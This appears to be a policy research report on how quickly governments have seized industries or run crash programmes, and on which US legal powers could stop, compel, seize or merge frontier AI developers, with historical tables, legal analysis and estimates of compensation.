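| Case | Trigger | Order and legal basis | Control in practice | Trigger to order | Order to control | What happened later |
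|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio stations | War, 6 April 1917 | 6 April 1917, under a 1912 radio law | 7 April 1917 | Same day | 1 day | Returned on 1 March 1920, except those the Navy had bought |
| Railroads | War, 6 April 1917 | 26 December 1917, under a 1916 army funding law | 28 December 1917, with traffic recovering by about March | 264 days | 2 days | Returned on 1 March 1920 |
| Airport screening | Attacks, 11 September 2001 | 19 November 2001, by a new law | 17 February 2002 with contractors; 19 November 2002 with federal staff | 69 days | 90 days; 365 days | Federal screening became permanent |
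| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Fall in share prices, 7 July 2008 | 6 September 2008, under a law of 30 July | 8 September 2008 | 61 days | 2 days | Still in conservatorship in November 2026 |
| Ant Group listing | Ma's speech, 24 October 2020 | 3 November 2020, under listing rules | 3 November 2020 (listing stopped) | 10 days | Same day | Restructuring, then a fine in July 2023 |
| For-profit tutoring | No single event; policy approved on 21 May 2021 | 24 July 2021, by a party and government directive | 31 December 2021 (deadline) | 64 days from approval | 160 days | Companies closed these classes or became non-profits |

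Governments took control fastest where the law was ready and the existing staff kept working. Airport screening took longest to integrate because the government chose to replace the whole workforce. These four well-known cases are consistent with the prediction that fast takeovers depend on a plan, an agency or a law that already exists, but they are only weak evidence for it. The Navy had all three in 1917, while the TSA began with none.

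The intervals also depend on which event they are measured from. The federal government took control of the railroads 266 days after the declaration of war, but only 34 days after the War Board's emergency order of 24 November. Lockhart traced the mortgage companies' troubles back to August 2007, when the boom in risky home loans was ending, more than a year before the takeover. Forecasts of how soon a government would respond to an AI incident have the same problem, because officials may ignore several early signs before one event leads them to act.

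### The crises missing from the table

The table includes only cases in which the government intervened, so it cannot show how likely a crisis is to cause a takeover. In several of the same crises, the government left other companies in private hands. When the September 2001 attacks threatened the airlines with bankruptcy, Congress offered them up to $15 billion in grants and loan guarantees within eleven days instead of taking them over. The government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac but not of Lehman Brothers, which filed for bankruptcy nine days later. In 1916 the railroads moved troops towards the Mexican border under a voluntary plan, which worked so well that the government had no reason to seize them.

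Daniels got control of radio in a day during the war, but he could not get it by legislation in peacetime with largely the same plan. In December 1916 he asked Congress to provide for buying all the commercial stations within two years. Radio companies and engineers objected, and the bill was still in committee when the war began. Daniels revived it after the armistice, citing the Navy's wartime record, but in January 1919 the committee unanimously set it aside. One congressman accused him of using public money to buy stations after the committee had refused to approve the purchase.

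The choice of cases probably makes takeovers look faster and more common than they are. If a government needs three years to take over an industry, the crisis may end before it finishes, and the attempt will not appear in a list of completed takeovers. Seizures that courts soon reverse, such as President Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills, are also easy to omit. A better study would start with a list of crises in important industries and record what the government had done after a fixed period, perhaps two years. Researchers could then estimate both how likely a takeover is and how long it takes.

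### What carries over to a frontier developer

The quick cases are most relevant to stopping work. To halt a training run, a government would need the company to obey, as owners did when the Navy closed their stations, or would need to cut off the company's computers. It would not need to understand the model or employ the people building it.

Keeping a frontier AI developer productive after a takeover would be harder than keeping trains running or mortgage payments flowing. Railroad employees and airport screeners could keep doing roughly the same job under new management, but AI researchers have to keep finding improvements. A laboratory that kept every service running but failed to train a competitive successor to its current model would soon fall behind.

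AI researchers could also leave more easily than railroad workers could. A railroad engineer who disliked federal control had few other railroads to join, since the government ran nearly all of them. A leading AI researcher could work abroad or, if the government had seized only one company, move to a competitor. The TSA could recruit from more than a million applicants, but far fewer people know how to train a frontier model.

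Pooling equipment might be easier than pooling the work. Railroads had exchanged freight cars since the 1860s and 1870s, so McAdoo could extend a familiar practice. Locomotives were harder to pool because each company designed them for the conditions on its own lines, and Dixon considered pooling them impractical in normal times. AI chips are like the freight cars because another developer can use them, though perhaps only after considerable adjustment. The software for training models is more like the locomotives because each company builds it around its own data and machines.

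These cases suggest that a US president with suitable legal authority could take formal control of AI developers in days, and that Congress could grant any missing authority in a few weeks or months if it agreed on what to do. They are a much weaker guide to how long integration would take. The railroads needed about three months to recover their normal pace, with experienced managers and staff who already understood the technology. Combining rival AI laboratories and then training a better model would probably take longer.

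## How quickly governments have built crash programmes

A crash programme has to produce something new, such as a bomb, a rocket or a vaccine, whereas the railroads Washington seized in 1917 were already running. Six crash programmes between 1939 and 2020 produced a result between ten months and six years after the event that triggered them. In some cases the government decided to act within weeks, but for the Manhattan Project it took more than two years to decide.

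### The Manhattan Project

On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany was probably working on them. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's official history, describes the slow start that followed. The economist Alexander Sachs did not get to discuss the letter with Roosevelt until 11 October. Roosevelt then set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. The government first funded the research in February 1940, with $6,000.

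There were scientific reasons for caution. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. By March 1940 physicists had shown that slow neutrons split the rare form, uranium-235. But a bomb needs fast neutrons, and nobody had enough separated uranium-235 to test whether they would work. One separating machine of the time would have needed 27,000 years to produce a gram. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, thought in 1939 that a bomb was unlikely.

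Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science, wanted evidence that the research would pay off during the war. A National Academy of Sciences committee told him in May 1941 that a bomb was not possible before 1945. Britain's MAUD Committee, however, calculated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would cause an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Bush saw a draft of its report in July, according to Gosling, but Briggs put his copies in a safe without showing them to his committee, according to the Nuclear Museum. The physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this when he flew to Washington to find out why nobody had replied.

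On 9 October 1941 Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move as fast as possible but not to begin production without further permission. This was 26 months after Einstein's letter and two months before Pearl Harbor. The American committee's estimate of 1945 proved correct, and the British estimate was about two years too early. But the British had offered a specific plan for a bomb that could affect the war.

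Organising the project took another eleven months. In May 1942 Bush's advisers could not tell which of four ways of making bomb material was best, so they recommended pursuing all four. The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District in August, but its first commander put off buying a production site in Tennessee. Leslie Groves took overall command on 17 September, and within two days he had begun acquiring the site and secured higher priority for scarce materials.

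Groves saved time by starting each step before the previous one was finished. He told the chemical company DuPont to begin designing the plutonium works on 1 December 1942, a day before Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. He dropped one of the four methods and took the other three towards full-scale production. He also skipped the usual pilot plants, which led to repeated shutdowns later. The project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Its scientists exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

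More than half of the 71 months between Einstein's letter to Roosevelt and the Trinity test had passed before Groves took command. Levin and Maas give the Manhattan Project's length as about three and a half years, which leaves out most of that early period. The exact division depends on which decision is treated as the project's start. Gosling thinks that no single decision created the project, and Roosevelt did not approve the full-scale plants until 28 December 1942.

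More money in 1939 might not have helped much, since nobody had yet shown that a bomb was practical. But the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls made the essential calculation in Britain in early 1940. A more energetic American committee might have saved a year, though probably not all 26 months.

### Car factories after Pearl Harbor

American companies built more than three million passenger cars in 1941. After the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December, the government ordered an end to civilian production, and the last cars left the assembly lines around 10 February 1942. The industry produced about $29 billion of military goods by 1945, roughly a fifth of the national total. American tank output rose from about 4,000 in 1941 to about 25,000 in 1942, and car companies built many of the tanks.

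Some of this work had begun well before the attack. Chrysler had agreed to build a tank factory in August 1940, and Ford had started its Willow Run bomber plant near Detroit in the spring of 1941. The plant was to build the B-24, a bomber designed by Consolidated, and Ford's engineers had to rework the drawings for mass production. The first complete bombers appeared in autumn 1942, but the plant did not reach its goal of one bomber an hour until 1944.

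The change also made factories less efficient. *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025) attributes most of the fall in American manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1945 to companies making goods they had little experience with. The car makers set up a council to share production methods and machine tools, but remained separate companies.

### Synthetic rubber

The wartime rubber programme is the closest of these cases to a merger of rival developers. The United States lost 97 per cent of its natural rubber supply after Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and then most of Southeast Asia's plantations. The main substitute was GR-S, a synthetic rubber made from roughly three parts butadiene to one part styrene. Only styrene was already on the market.

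Officials had known of the danger for years. According to Field's timeline, Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had rights to German synthetic rubber, first approached military planners in January 1939. In September 1940 the president's defence advisers warned him about the rubber supply and said synthetic plants would take eighteen months to build. They wanted plants that could produce 100,000 tons a year. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending, rejected the proposal and cancelled the whole programme in February 1941. He agreed to a 40,000-ton version in May after the head of the production office intervened. Construction had not begun on any butadiene plant when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

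On 12 January 1942, sixteen months after the advisers' warning, the government set a target of 400,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year. By late April the target was 800,000. Tyre, oil and chemical companies would build and run the plants, which the government would own, and a public corporation, Rubber Reserve, would supervise the programme. The Library of Congress's *The Synthetic Rubber Project* dates the agreement on a common formula to 26 March.

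The companies gave up their patents quickly. Time magazine reported that the American owners pooled theirs in Rubber Reserve on 19 December 1941, twelve days after Pearl Harbor, largely because of pressure from the Justice Department. The companies took longer to agree on how to share know-how. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee, describes a separate agreement for each part of the process. The companies reached one on styrene in March 1942, one on preparing the rubber for use in July, and one on butadiene only in September.

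The government could have seized the patents and left the courts to settle compensation, but it preferred to negotiate. For butadiene and styrene it paid a flat royalty of an eighth of a cent a pound, which the companies divided among themselves. Standard Oil and the four largest tyre makers exchanged information about GR-S through a committee, and Solo thinks this worked well enough while only a few big firms took part. Butadiene and styrene producers had to exchange information through a single technical adviser, who also settled patent disputes and had two other part-time jobs. A company could request only data it already knew a competitor had, and it had to justify each request.

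The payments also discouraged companies from using what they learned. A company that adopted a rival's better process had to give that rival a larger share of its own royalty. It gained nothing from the lower costs, because the government paid them. Research contracts likewise paid for effort, not results.

Solo was one of the programme's harshest critics, but cooperation did help in the laboratory. According to PSLC, a teaching website about polymers, eleven university groups joined the work. Researchers at the University of Illinois discovered that differences between soaps explained why some batches were slow to start reacting. William Baker of Bell Telephone Laboratories found a way to measure how much styrene the rubber contained. These small improvements to a known process mattered to every plant.

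The government had a harder time choosing between processes, because it had hardly any experts of its own. Butadiene can be made from petroleum or alcohol. The early plans relied almost entirely on petroleum, using methods untested on a large scale, although European countries already made butadiene from alcohol. Jones later told investigators, "I thought that all you could do with alcohol was to drink it." Under pressure from farm-state senators, officials discovered in May 1942 that the country could produce almost twice as much alcohol as they had thought. They then planned to use alcohol for more than a quarter of GR-S output.

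In August Roosevelt asked three outsiders, led by the financier Bernard Baruch, to review the programme. A month later their Rubber Survey Committee recommended nationwide petrol rationing and a speed limit of 35 miles an hour to make existing tyres last until the plants were ready. It kept the chosen processes because changing them so late would have caused more disruption. On 17 September, eight months after the government set its first large target, Roosevelt created the post of Rubber Director.

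PSLC gives GR-S output as 3,721 tons in 1942, 182,259 in 1943, 670,268 in 1944 and 756,042 in 1945. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) has almost the same figure for 1945 and says the government controlled about 51 plants. Output grew quickly, but the committee had wanted 450,000 tons in 1943, the year it considered most critical. More than four-fifths of the butadiene that year was made from alcohol. The petroleum plants were late, partly because they competed with aviation fuel production for raw materials, equipment and workers. By mid-1944 unused synthetic rubber was piling up, because the largest tyres still required natural rubber.

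The rubber programme came close to state consolidation. The government owned the plants, paid for the research and bought the product. But each company kept its own staff and could add its own patented improvements to the plant it ran. That gave the operators an advantage when the government sold the plants after the war, and Goodyear bought two of them in 1954.

### Hiroshima, Sputnik and COVID-19

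The Soviet Union had a small atomic project before the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Igor Kurchatov had led it since 1943, and spies had supplied detailed information about the American work. On 20 August Stalin put the project under a special committee led by Lavrentiy Beria, head of the NKVD, the interior ministry, and gave it almost unlimited resources. The first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949. Soviet scientists knew that a bomb would work and had a description of one, but they still needed four years, largely because they had to find uranium and build reactors.

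When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957, the United States already had a rocket that could launch one. The US Army put the first American satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958. President Eisenhower signed the law creating the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) on 29 July, and the agency opened on 1 October. It could begin at once because it took over an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 employees and three large laboratories. Combining the rest of the government's space work took longer, and the Army did not hand over Wernher von Braun's rocket team until July 1960. NASA put its first astronaut into orbit in February 1962.

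Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, left the developers separate. The government declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020 and announced the programme on 15 May. It backed six vaccines from competing companies and paid for large-scale manufacturing before anyone knew which would work. It also helped the companies get scarce supplies, and government scientists coordinated most of the trials to make their results comparable. Pfizer accepted an advance order but no development money. Regulators authorised its vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

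The companies had a head start. Moderna had begun its first human trial in March, using a technique it had been developing for years. Producing the vaccines took longer than proving they worked. The programme aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but manufacturers had released only about 64 million by the end of that month.

### The intervals compared

| Programme | Trigger | Trigger to decision | Decision to organisation | Organisation to result |
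|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Einstein's letter, 2 August 1939 | 26 months, to Roosevelt's go-ahead | 11 months, to Groves taking command | 34 months, to the Trinity test |
| Car factories | Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941 | About 1 month, to the order ending civilian production | Less than 1 month, to the last civilian cars | About 11 months, to the end of a year in which tank output rose sixfold |
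| Synthetic rubber | Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941 | 1 month, to the 400,000-ton target | 8 months, to the creation of the Rubber Director's post | About 21 months, to a surplus in mid-1944 |
| Soviet bomb | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 14 days, to Stalin's order | Same day | 48 months, to the first test |
| NASA | Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | 10 months, to the law | 2 months, to the agency's opening | 41 months, to the first American in orbit |
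| Operation Warp Speed | Public health emergency, 31 January 2020 | 3.5 months, to the announcement | Same day | 7 months, to the first authorised vaccine |

Governments decided fastest when an event confirmed what their advisers had been telling them. Einstein could give Roosevelt only a theoretical argument that an atomic bomb would work, whereas Hiroshima proved it. The one-month decision on rubber is misleading, because officials had resisted the plan for fifteen months before Pearl Harbor made it impossible to refuse. Every programme that moved quickly had people, designs or plants to build on, as one would expect if governments in a crisis mostly carry out existing plans.

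The cases also give some support to the prediction that war and foreign breakthroughs lead to pooled projects. The bomb, rubber and space programmes each put separate efforts under common direction, while the response to a disease left rival companies competing. The car industry is an exception, because its companies stayed separate even in wartime.

### The programmes that failed

All six programmes eventually produced something close to what the government wanted, so their intervals are probably nearer to a best case than an average. Several countries were studying nuclear fission in 1940, but only the United States had a bomb by the end of the war. Gosling writes that Germany was little closer to one in 1945 than it had been at the start, because its government never settled on a coherent strategy. Wartime shortages hampered Japan's project, and Britain could not afford a full programme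 of its own.

The rubber crisis also produced a failure. In March 1942 Congress provided $45 million for an emergency programme based mainly on guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. But guayule takes four years to mature, however much money is spent on it, and the growers ploughed up most of the crop before it could yield much. Field notes that an Army major, Dwight Eisenhower, had recommended subsidising guayule in 1930. Planting in the 1930s could have made a real difference.

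Japan's Fifth Generation project is a closer parallel to AI. In 1982 the government brought together researchers from eight competing computer companies to build machines that could reason. The project ended a decade later without the commercial breakthrough its planners had hoped for.

Levin and Maas point out that large engineering efforts built the atomic bomb, landed people on the Moon and sequenced the human genome. These are all successes, so they cannot show how often such efforts fail. Levin and Maas also allow that nine out of ten attempts to sprint to AGI might be premature. A government considering such a programme would need to know how likely it was to fail as well as how long success would take.

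### What carries over to AI

Groves had to build an industry for the Manhattan Project, but a government taking over frontier AI development would start with the companies' trained staff, large data centres and working models. Operation Warp Speed is therefore a better guide to the pace of an AI programme. The government got its vaccines in seven months while the vaccine companies continued to compete, so Warp Speed does not show that a merger is needed for speed. Officials who wanted to merge AI developers would need some other reason, such as security or ending the race between them.

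Expanding computing power would still take time. The government could reassign existing chips by order, although a single training run is difficult to spread across data centres hundreds of miles apart. A much larger run would need new buildings, chips and electricity. In 2024 xAI said it had built a data centre with 100,000 chips in 122 days, using an empty factory and gas turbines. Large data centres more often take a year or longer, and chip factories and major power lines take several years. Priority orders would help one project by taking equipment from others, much as the rubber and aviation fuel programmes held each other back.

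Merged AI developers could have the same problems sharing know-how as the rubber companies did. AI companies rely more on trade secrets than on patents, and much of what they know is in their employees' heads and in unpublished code. A government could order them to hand over documents, but a competitor would not always know what to ask for. If the merged project repeated the terms of the rubber agreements, each team might also have a financial reason to keep using its own methods. Paying teams for improvements that the whole project adopted would avoid that mistake.

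The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American atomic bomb, even with a stolen design, but a government that stole a finished model's weights would need only enough computers to run it. A merged American project could therefore lose its lead much faster than the Manhattan Project did, unless it improved security before bringing all the best models together.

An AI programme also could not count on the freedom Groves had. Gosling thinks secrecy let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. AI companies have customers, shareholders and foreign employees, and many people would notice if several companies stopped releasing models. A war might give officials some of the same freedom, but a gradual rise in AI capability probably would not.

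The delay before a decision is the part of this history most likely to repeat, because it depends on what officials believe rather than on industrial capacity. Roosevelt already had a warning from Albert Einstein when the MAUD Committee gave him estimates of the bomb's size and when it could be ready, along with a method for making it. A president considering a merger of AI developers would need similarly specific estimates of what the combined project could do that the separate companies could not, how many chips it would take, and how soon it could be ready.

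## Legal powers to seize or merge AI companies, and the practical obstacles

Once a president had decided to take control of AI development, the law would be the next source of delay. Existing powers let the government stop a model within hours and move its own orders to the front of a company's queue. But no current law lets a president take ownership of a healthy AI company or force it to merge with its competitors. Congress could pass such a law, although it would have trouble making the researchers stay.

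### Powers that stop or block

Export controls work fastest. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a product leaves the country, and letting a foreigner use controlled technology inside the United States also counts as an export. The June directive to Anthropic therefore covered even the company's foreign employees, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Export controls don't give officials a copy of the model or any say over how the company trains the next one.

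Under a 1977 law, a president who declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad can freeze property and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that these powers and export controls on chips could stop any frontier developer from moving abroad. Neither requires a vote in Congress. The Supreme Court ruled in early 2026 that the 1977 law does not authorise tariffs, but Redwood Research considers that case different because tariffs are taxes. A freeze could cripple a developer with foreign investors, but it would not give the government ownership. The law allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners involved in them.

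The government can also stop buying from a company and bar its contractors from using the company's products in military work. When the Pentagon did this to Anthropic, it gave itself six months to switch, according to Lawfare, a legal website. Exclusion may frighten a company into cooperating, but if it doesn't, the government has less access to the technology than before.

### The Defense Production Act

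The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. It originally let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Act's strongest remaining powers are in Title I. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how they might apply to an AI company.

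Defence officials regularly issue priority orders, which put the government ahead of other customers for something the company already sells, such as access to a model. The Act also lets the president force a company to accept a contract, and it lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how broadly the courts would let them use it.

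The regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, so it matters a lot whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. If officials want a model without the contract terms that forbid certain uses, they can argue that the model itself is unchanged, while the company can reply that it has never sold the model without those terms. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.

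An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend. The Act's definition of services does include developing critical technology, but a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The company could also claim that forcing it to build a model with different values violates its freedom of speech. A demand for the weights would probably also meet the "new product" objection, since the leading American developers mostly sell access to their best models, not copies.

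Hastings-Woodhouse's scenario of depriving rival developers of chips also relies on the allocation power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president would first have to find that chips were scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not meet its needs otherwise without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Cloud providers would have little reason to resist, because under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, nobody who obeys an order under the Act is liable for damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid. An AI developer that lost its rented chips this way would therefore find it hard to sue its provider.

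Because disobeying an order is a crime, Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary block, which it might get within days. That would be soon enough to stop a long retraining project, but it might be too late to stop officials from copying the weights.

### Cooperation without antitrust liability

Section 708 of the Act comes closest to allowing a merger, though only with the companies' consent. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors if he finds that conditions may directly threaten national defence. Competitors who coordinate their work can otherwise break antitrust law, and Kannegieter notes that even a joint agreement to pause development would be a hard case.

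The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) describes the terms of these agreements. Officials help write the agreement, and a government sponsor calls or approves every meeting at which the companies make decisions. In return, a company that kept to the agreement has a defence against antitrust claims. This defence is narrower than the complete immunity the president could grant before 1975, and it probably does not cover claims under state consumer protection laws.

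In a recent precedent for agreements between rivals, the government approved updated agreements in April 2026 between American nuclear companies on every stage of the fuel supply, from mining to reprocessing, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium's Updated Voluntary*. Such agreements take time to set up, even in a crisis. President Trump authorised agreements on medical supplies on 27 March 2020, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published the first draft 53 days later.

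### The Act's expiry date

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary, and those parts lapsed in October and November 2025. A stopgap funding bill moved their next expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the bill became law on 2 September. In October the government was still using the Act to offer up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

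The president's power to issue priority orders will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends the Defense Production Act again. The provisions on voluntary agreements and liability do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A lapse would therefore end the power to compel AI companies but leave the legal basis for a consortium.

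A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 and limit Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August. The new limit might not delay a president much, because he can declare a national emergency himself.

### Truman and the steel mills

In early 1952 the United States was fighting in Korea, and its steelworkers had been working without a contract since the end of December. A federal board recommended a pay rise, but the companies refused to grant it unless the government let them raise prices by more than its controls allowed. The union called a strike for 9 April.

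On 8 April President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills, arguing that a stoppage would endanger the troops. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running their mills for the government, so the takeover was complete within hours and production continued.

The companies went to court at once. One federal judge refused on 9 April to block the seizure, but another, David Pine, ruled on 29 April that it was illegal. An appeals court suspended his ruling the next day. The Supreme Court agreed on 3 May to take the case, heard arguments on 12 and 13 May, and ruled against Truman by six votes to three on 2 June. The government had held the mills for 55 days. Truman returned them immediately, and the workers began a strike that lasted more than seven weeks.

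Truman had not relied on any particular law. The Taft-Hartley Act would have let him ask a court to delay the strike for 80 days, but he chose not to use it. When Congress wrote that act in 1947, it rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants during labour disputes. Two other laws allowed seizures, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* held that a president may seize private property only if an act of Congress or the Constitution gives him the power.

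Judges now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

- A president who acts with the express or implied approval of Congress has the most power, because he can add Congress's authority to his own.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where the answer may depend on events.
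- A president who acts against the express or implied will of Congress has the least power, and can rely only on what the Constitution gives him alone.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. A president who used the Defense Production Act to get priority access to a model would be in the first, and one who sent inspectors into laboratories without a law on the subject might be in the second. Seizing a whole AI company by executive order would probably belong in the third, because Congress let the requisition power expire and attached conditions to the seizure powers it kept.

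The Supreme Court ended the 1952 steel seizure in about eight weeks, and a steel mill changes little in that time. A seizure of the same length could do lasting damage to an AI company. Officials could copy its model weights and study its code, and some of its best researchers might leave. A court could return the company to its owners but could not undo any of this.

### Seizure laws still in force

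Presidents can still use one of the laws Truman passed over, the Military Selective Service Act (Title 50 of the U.S. Code). It lets the president order goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. If the supplier refuses or fails to deliver them, the president may immediately take possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and have a government agency run it.

For orders above $25 million, the president must first notify two committees of Congress and wait 60 days. Long recesses don't count towards the 60 days, so the wait can easily last longer than two months. Either house may reject the order during that time, although a 1983 Supreme Court decision against vetoes by a single house makes this power doubtful. A smaller order would avoid the wait. The law covers "articles or materials", and a court would have to decide whether a trained model counts as either.

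A similar power in Title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Armed Forces*) has no waiting period, but it applies only in war or when war is imminent. It covers plants that make military supplies or could readily do so. The government might persuade a court that a data centre is such a plant.

Under both laws, the government can take possession but must pay fair rent, and the company keeps ownership. Neither law lets officials conscript the company's employees. The Military Selective Service Act used to authorise a military draft as well, but new inductions ended in July 1973, and resuming them would require another law.

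### A new act of Congress

Congress could authorise anything that existing laws leave out, including a merger. The main constitutional difficulty would be compensating the owners. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), an essay on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objects to Sanders's plan to take half the stock of large AI companies without paying for it. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the essay argues that by the same reasoning the government could take half of anyone's house. It argues that pressing companies to give up shares through subsidies or regulation would raise fewer constitutional problems.

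The best American example of a merger by law is Conrail. Congress passed an act to combine the bankrupt Penn Central and several smaller railroads, and the president signed it in January 1974. Conrail began running trains on 1 April 1976, almost 27 months later, and disputes over compensation continued into the 1980s. Planners spent much of that time deciding which lines to keep, a step an AI merger would not require. But the owners of bankrupt railroads had far less power to resist than Google would.

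| Power | Stop a model | Compel work | Transfer weights | Transfer ownership | Merge rivals | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Yes, for foreigners | No | No | No | No | Hours |
| Emergency economic powers | Perhaps, by freezing money | No | No | Only some foreign property in a conflict | No | Days |
| Procurement exclusion | Only in government work | No | No | No | No | Days to order, months to phase out |
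| Defense Production Act: priority orders and forced contracts | No | Yes for existing services, disputed for new ones | Disputed | No | No | Days or weeks |
| Defense Production Act: allocation | Perhaps, by moving chips | Disputed | Disputed | No | Indirectly, by leaving one project with enough chips | Weeks, but largely untested |
| Defense Production Act: voluntary agreements | By consent | By consent | By consent | No | By consent, as a consortium | Months |
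| Military Selective Service Act | Perhaps, by running the facility | Not from individuals | Perhaps | No | No | Over 60 days for large orders |
| Wartime plant seizure | Perhaps, by running the plant | Not from individuals | Perhaps | No | No | Immediate after a refusal |
| New act of Congress | Yes | Yes from companies | Yes, with payment | Yes, with payment | Yes | Weeks to years |

### What the government would owe

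The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, which normally means its market value. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, a figure also given in Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). That month, OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $730 billion, not counting the new investment, and SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. At those prices, the three companies would have cost about $1.4 trillion, roughly a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year. Google's AI laboratory would add to the total, but it has no market price of its own.

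A court would base compensation on the company's value on the day of the taking, which could be very different from its value today. Fear of a seizure might drive the price down, but courts usually ignore changes in value caused by the government's own project. The Defense Production Act's fund could cover almost none of the compensation, since it can carry over only $750 million from one year to the next.

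Renting an AI developer would cost the government less at first than buying it. When the government ran the railroads during the First World War, it promised each company its average annual operating income from the three years before July 1917. An AI developer that had been losing money would get nothing under that formula, so a court would have to estimate what a willing tenant would pay. If the annual rent were 10 per cent of its February valuation, Anthropic would cost $38 billion a year. The government might owe more if the business deteriorated under its control. After the Army temporarily took over a laundry, the Supreme Court held in 1949 that the owner was owed payment for lost customers as well as for the use of the building.

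Even if the government took only a copy of the weights, it could owe the developer a lot of money, because the Supreme Court decided in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. According to Lawfare, xAI has made a similar argument against a California law that requires companies to disclose information about their training data. An ordinary restriction on releasing a model usually requires no payment, so officials have another reason to prefer one.

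Compensation need not delay a takeover, since the government can take property first and let the owners sue afterwards. But the need to pay owners strengthens the case for involving Congress. Justice William Douglas argued in the steel case that only Congress can authorise a seizure because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it.

### Why weights and buildings are not enough

A government that held a developer's weights could run the current model, but it would need the employees' unwritten knowledge to train a better one. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, describes that knowledge in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* Researchers choose many training settings by judgment or luck. Sometimes an experiment works much better than expected and nobody can explain why. Much of a laboratory's lead can depend on a few people with experience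 in different specialities.

AI researchers can leave their employers easily. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many senior researchers are rich enough not to need a job. Meta's experience suggests that money alone cannot replace an established team. Meta offered researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind tens of millions of dollars each, but by early 2026 it had not caught up with the leading laboratories, according to jhallard.

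The essay describes a hypothetical case in which a government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. The company obeys, but the work takes twice as long as usual because people stop staying late and start protecting themselves with paperwork. Three or four senior researchers resign. Investors become nervous, the company can't pay for the computers it has ordered, and the government has to rescue it. By the time officials take charge, customers and staff have moved to competitors with better models.

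This is one insider's imagined case, and it depends on employees having somewhere better to go. Consolidating the whole industry could therefore cause fewer departures than seizing one company. It would also leave no domestic competitor to overtake the government if the project went badly.

Foreign researchers might have to leave even if they wanted to stay, because the government generally grants full security clearances only to American citizens. Vetting even a citizen can take months. The government could exempt foreign researchers, but it would then have to accept more of the espionage risk that a takeover is supposed to reduce.

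The companies' equipment is also hard to combine. Google trains its models on chips it designs, while OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia chips. Anthropic uses both, along with Amazon's. Moving a large training system from one kind of chip to another can take months. AI coding tools should shorten this work, though engineers would still have to check whether the transferred system trained equally well.

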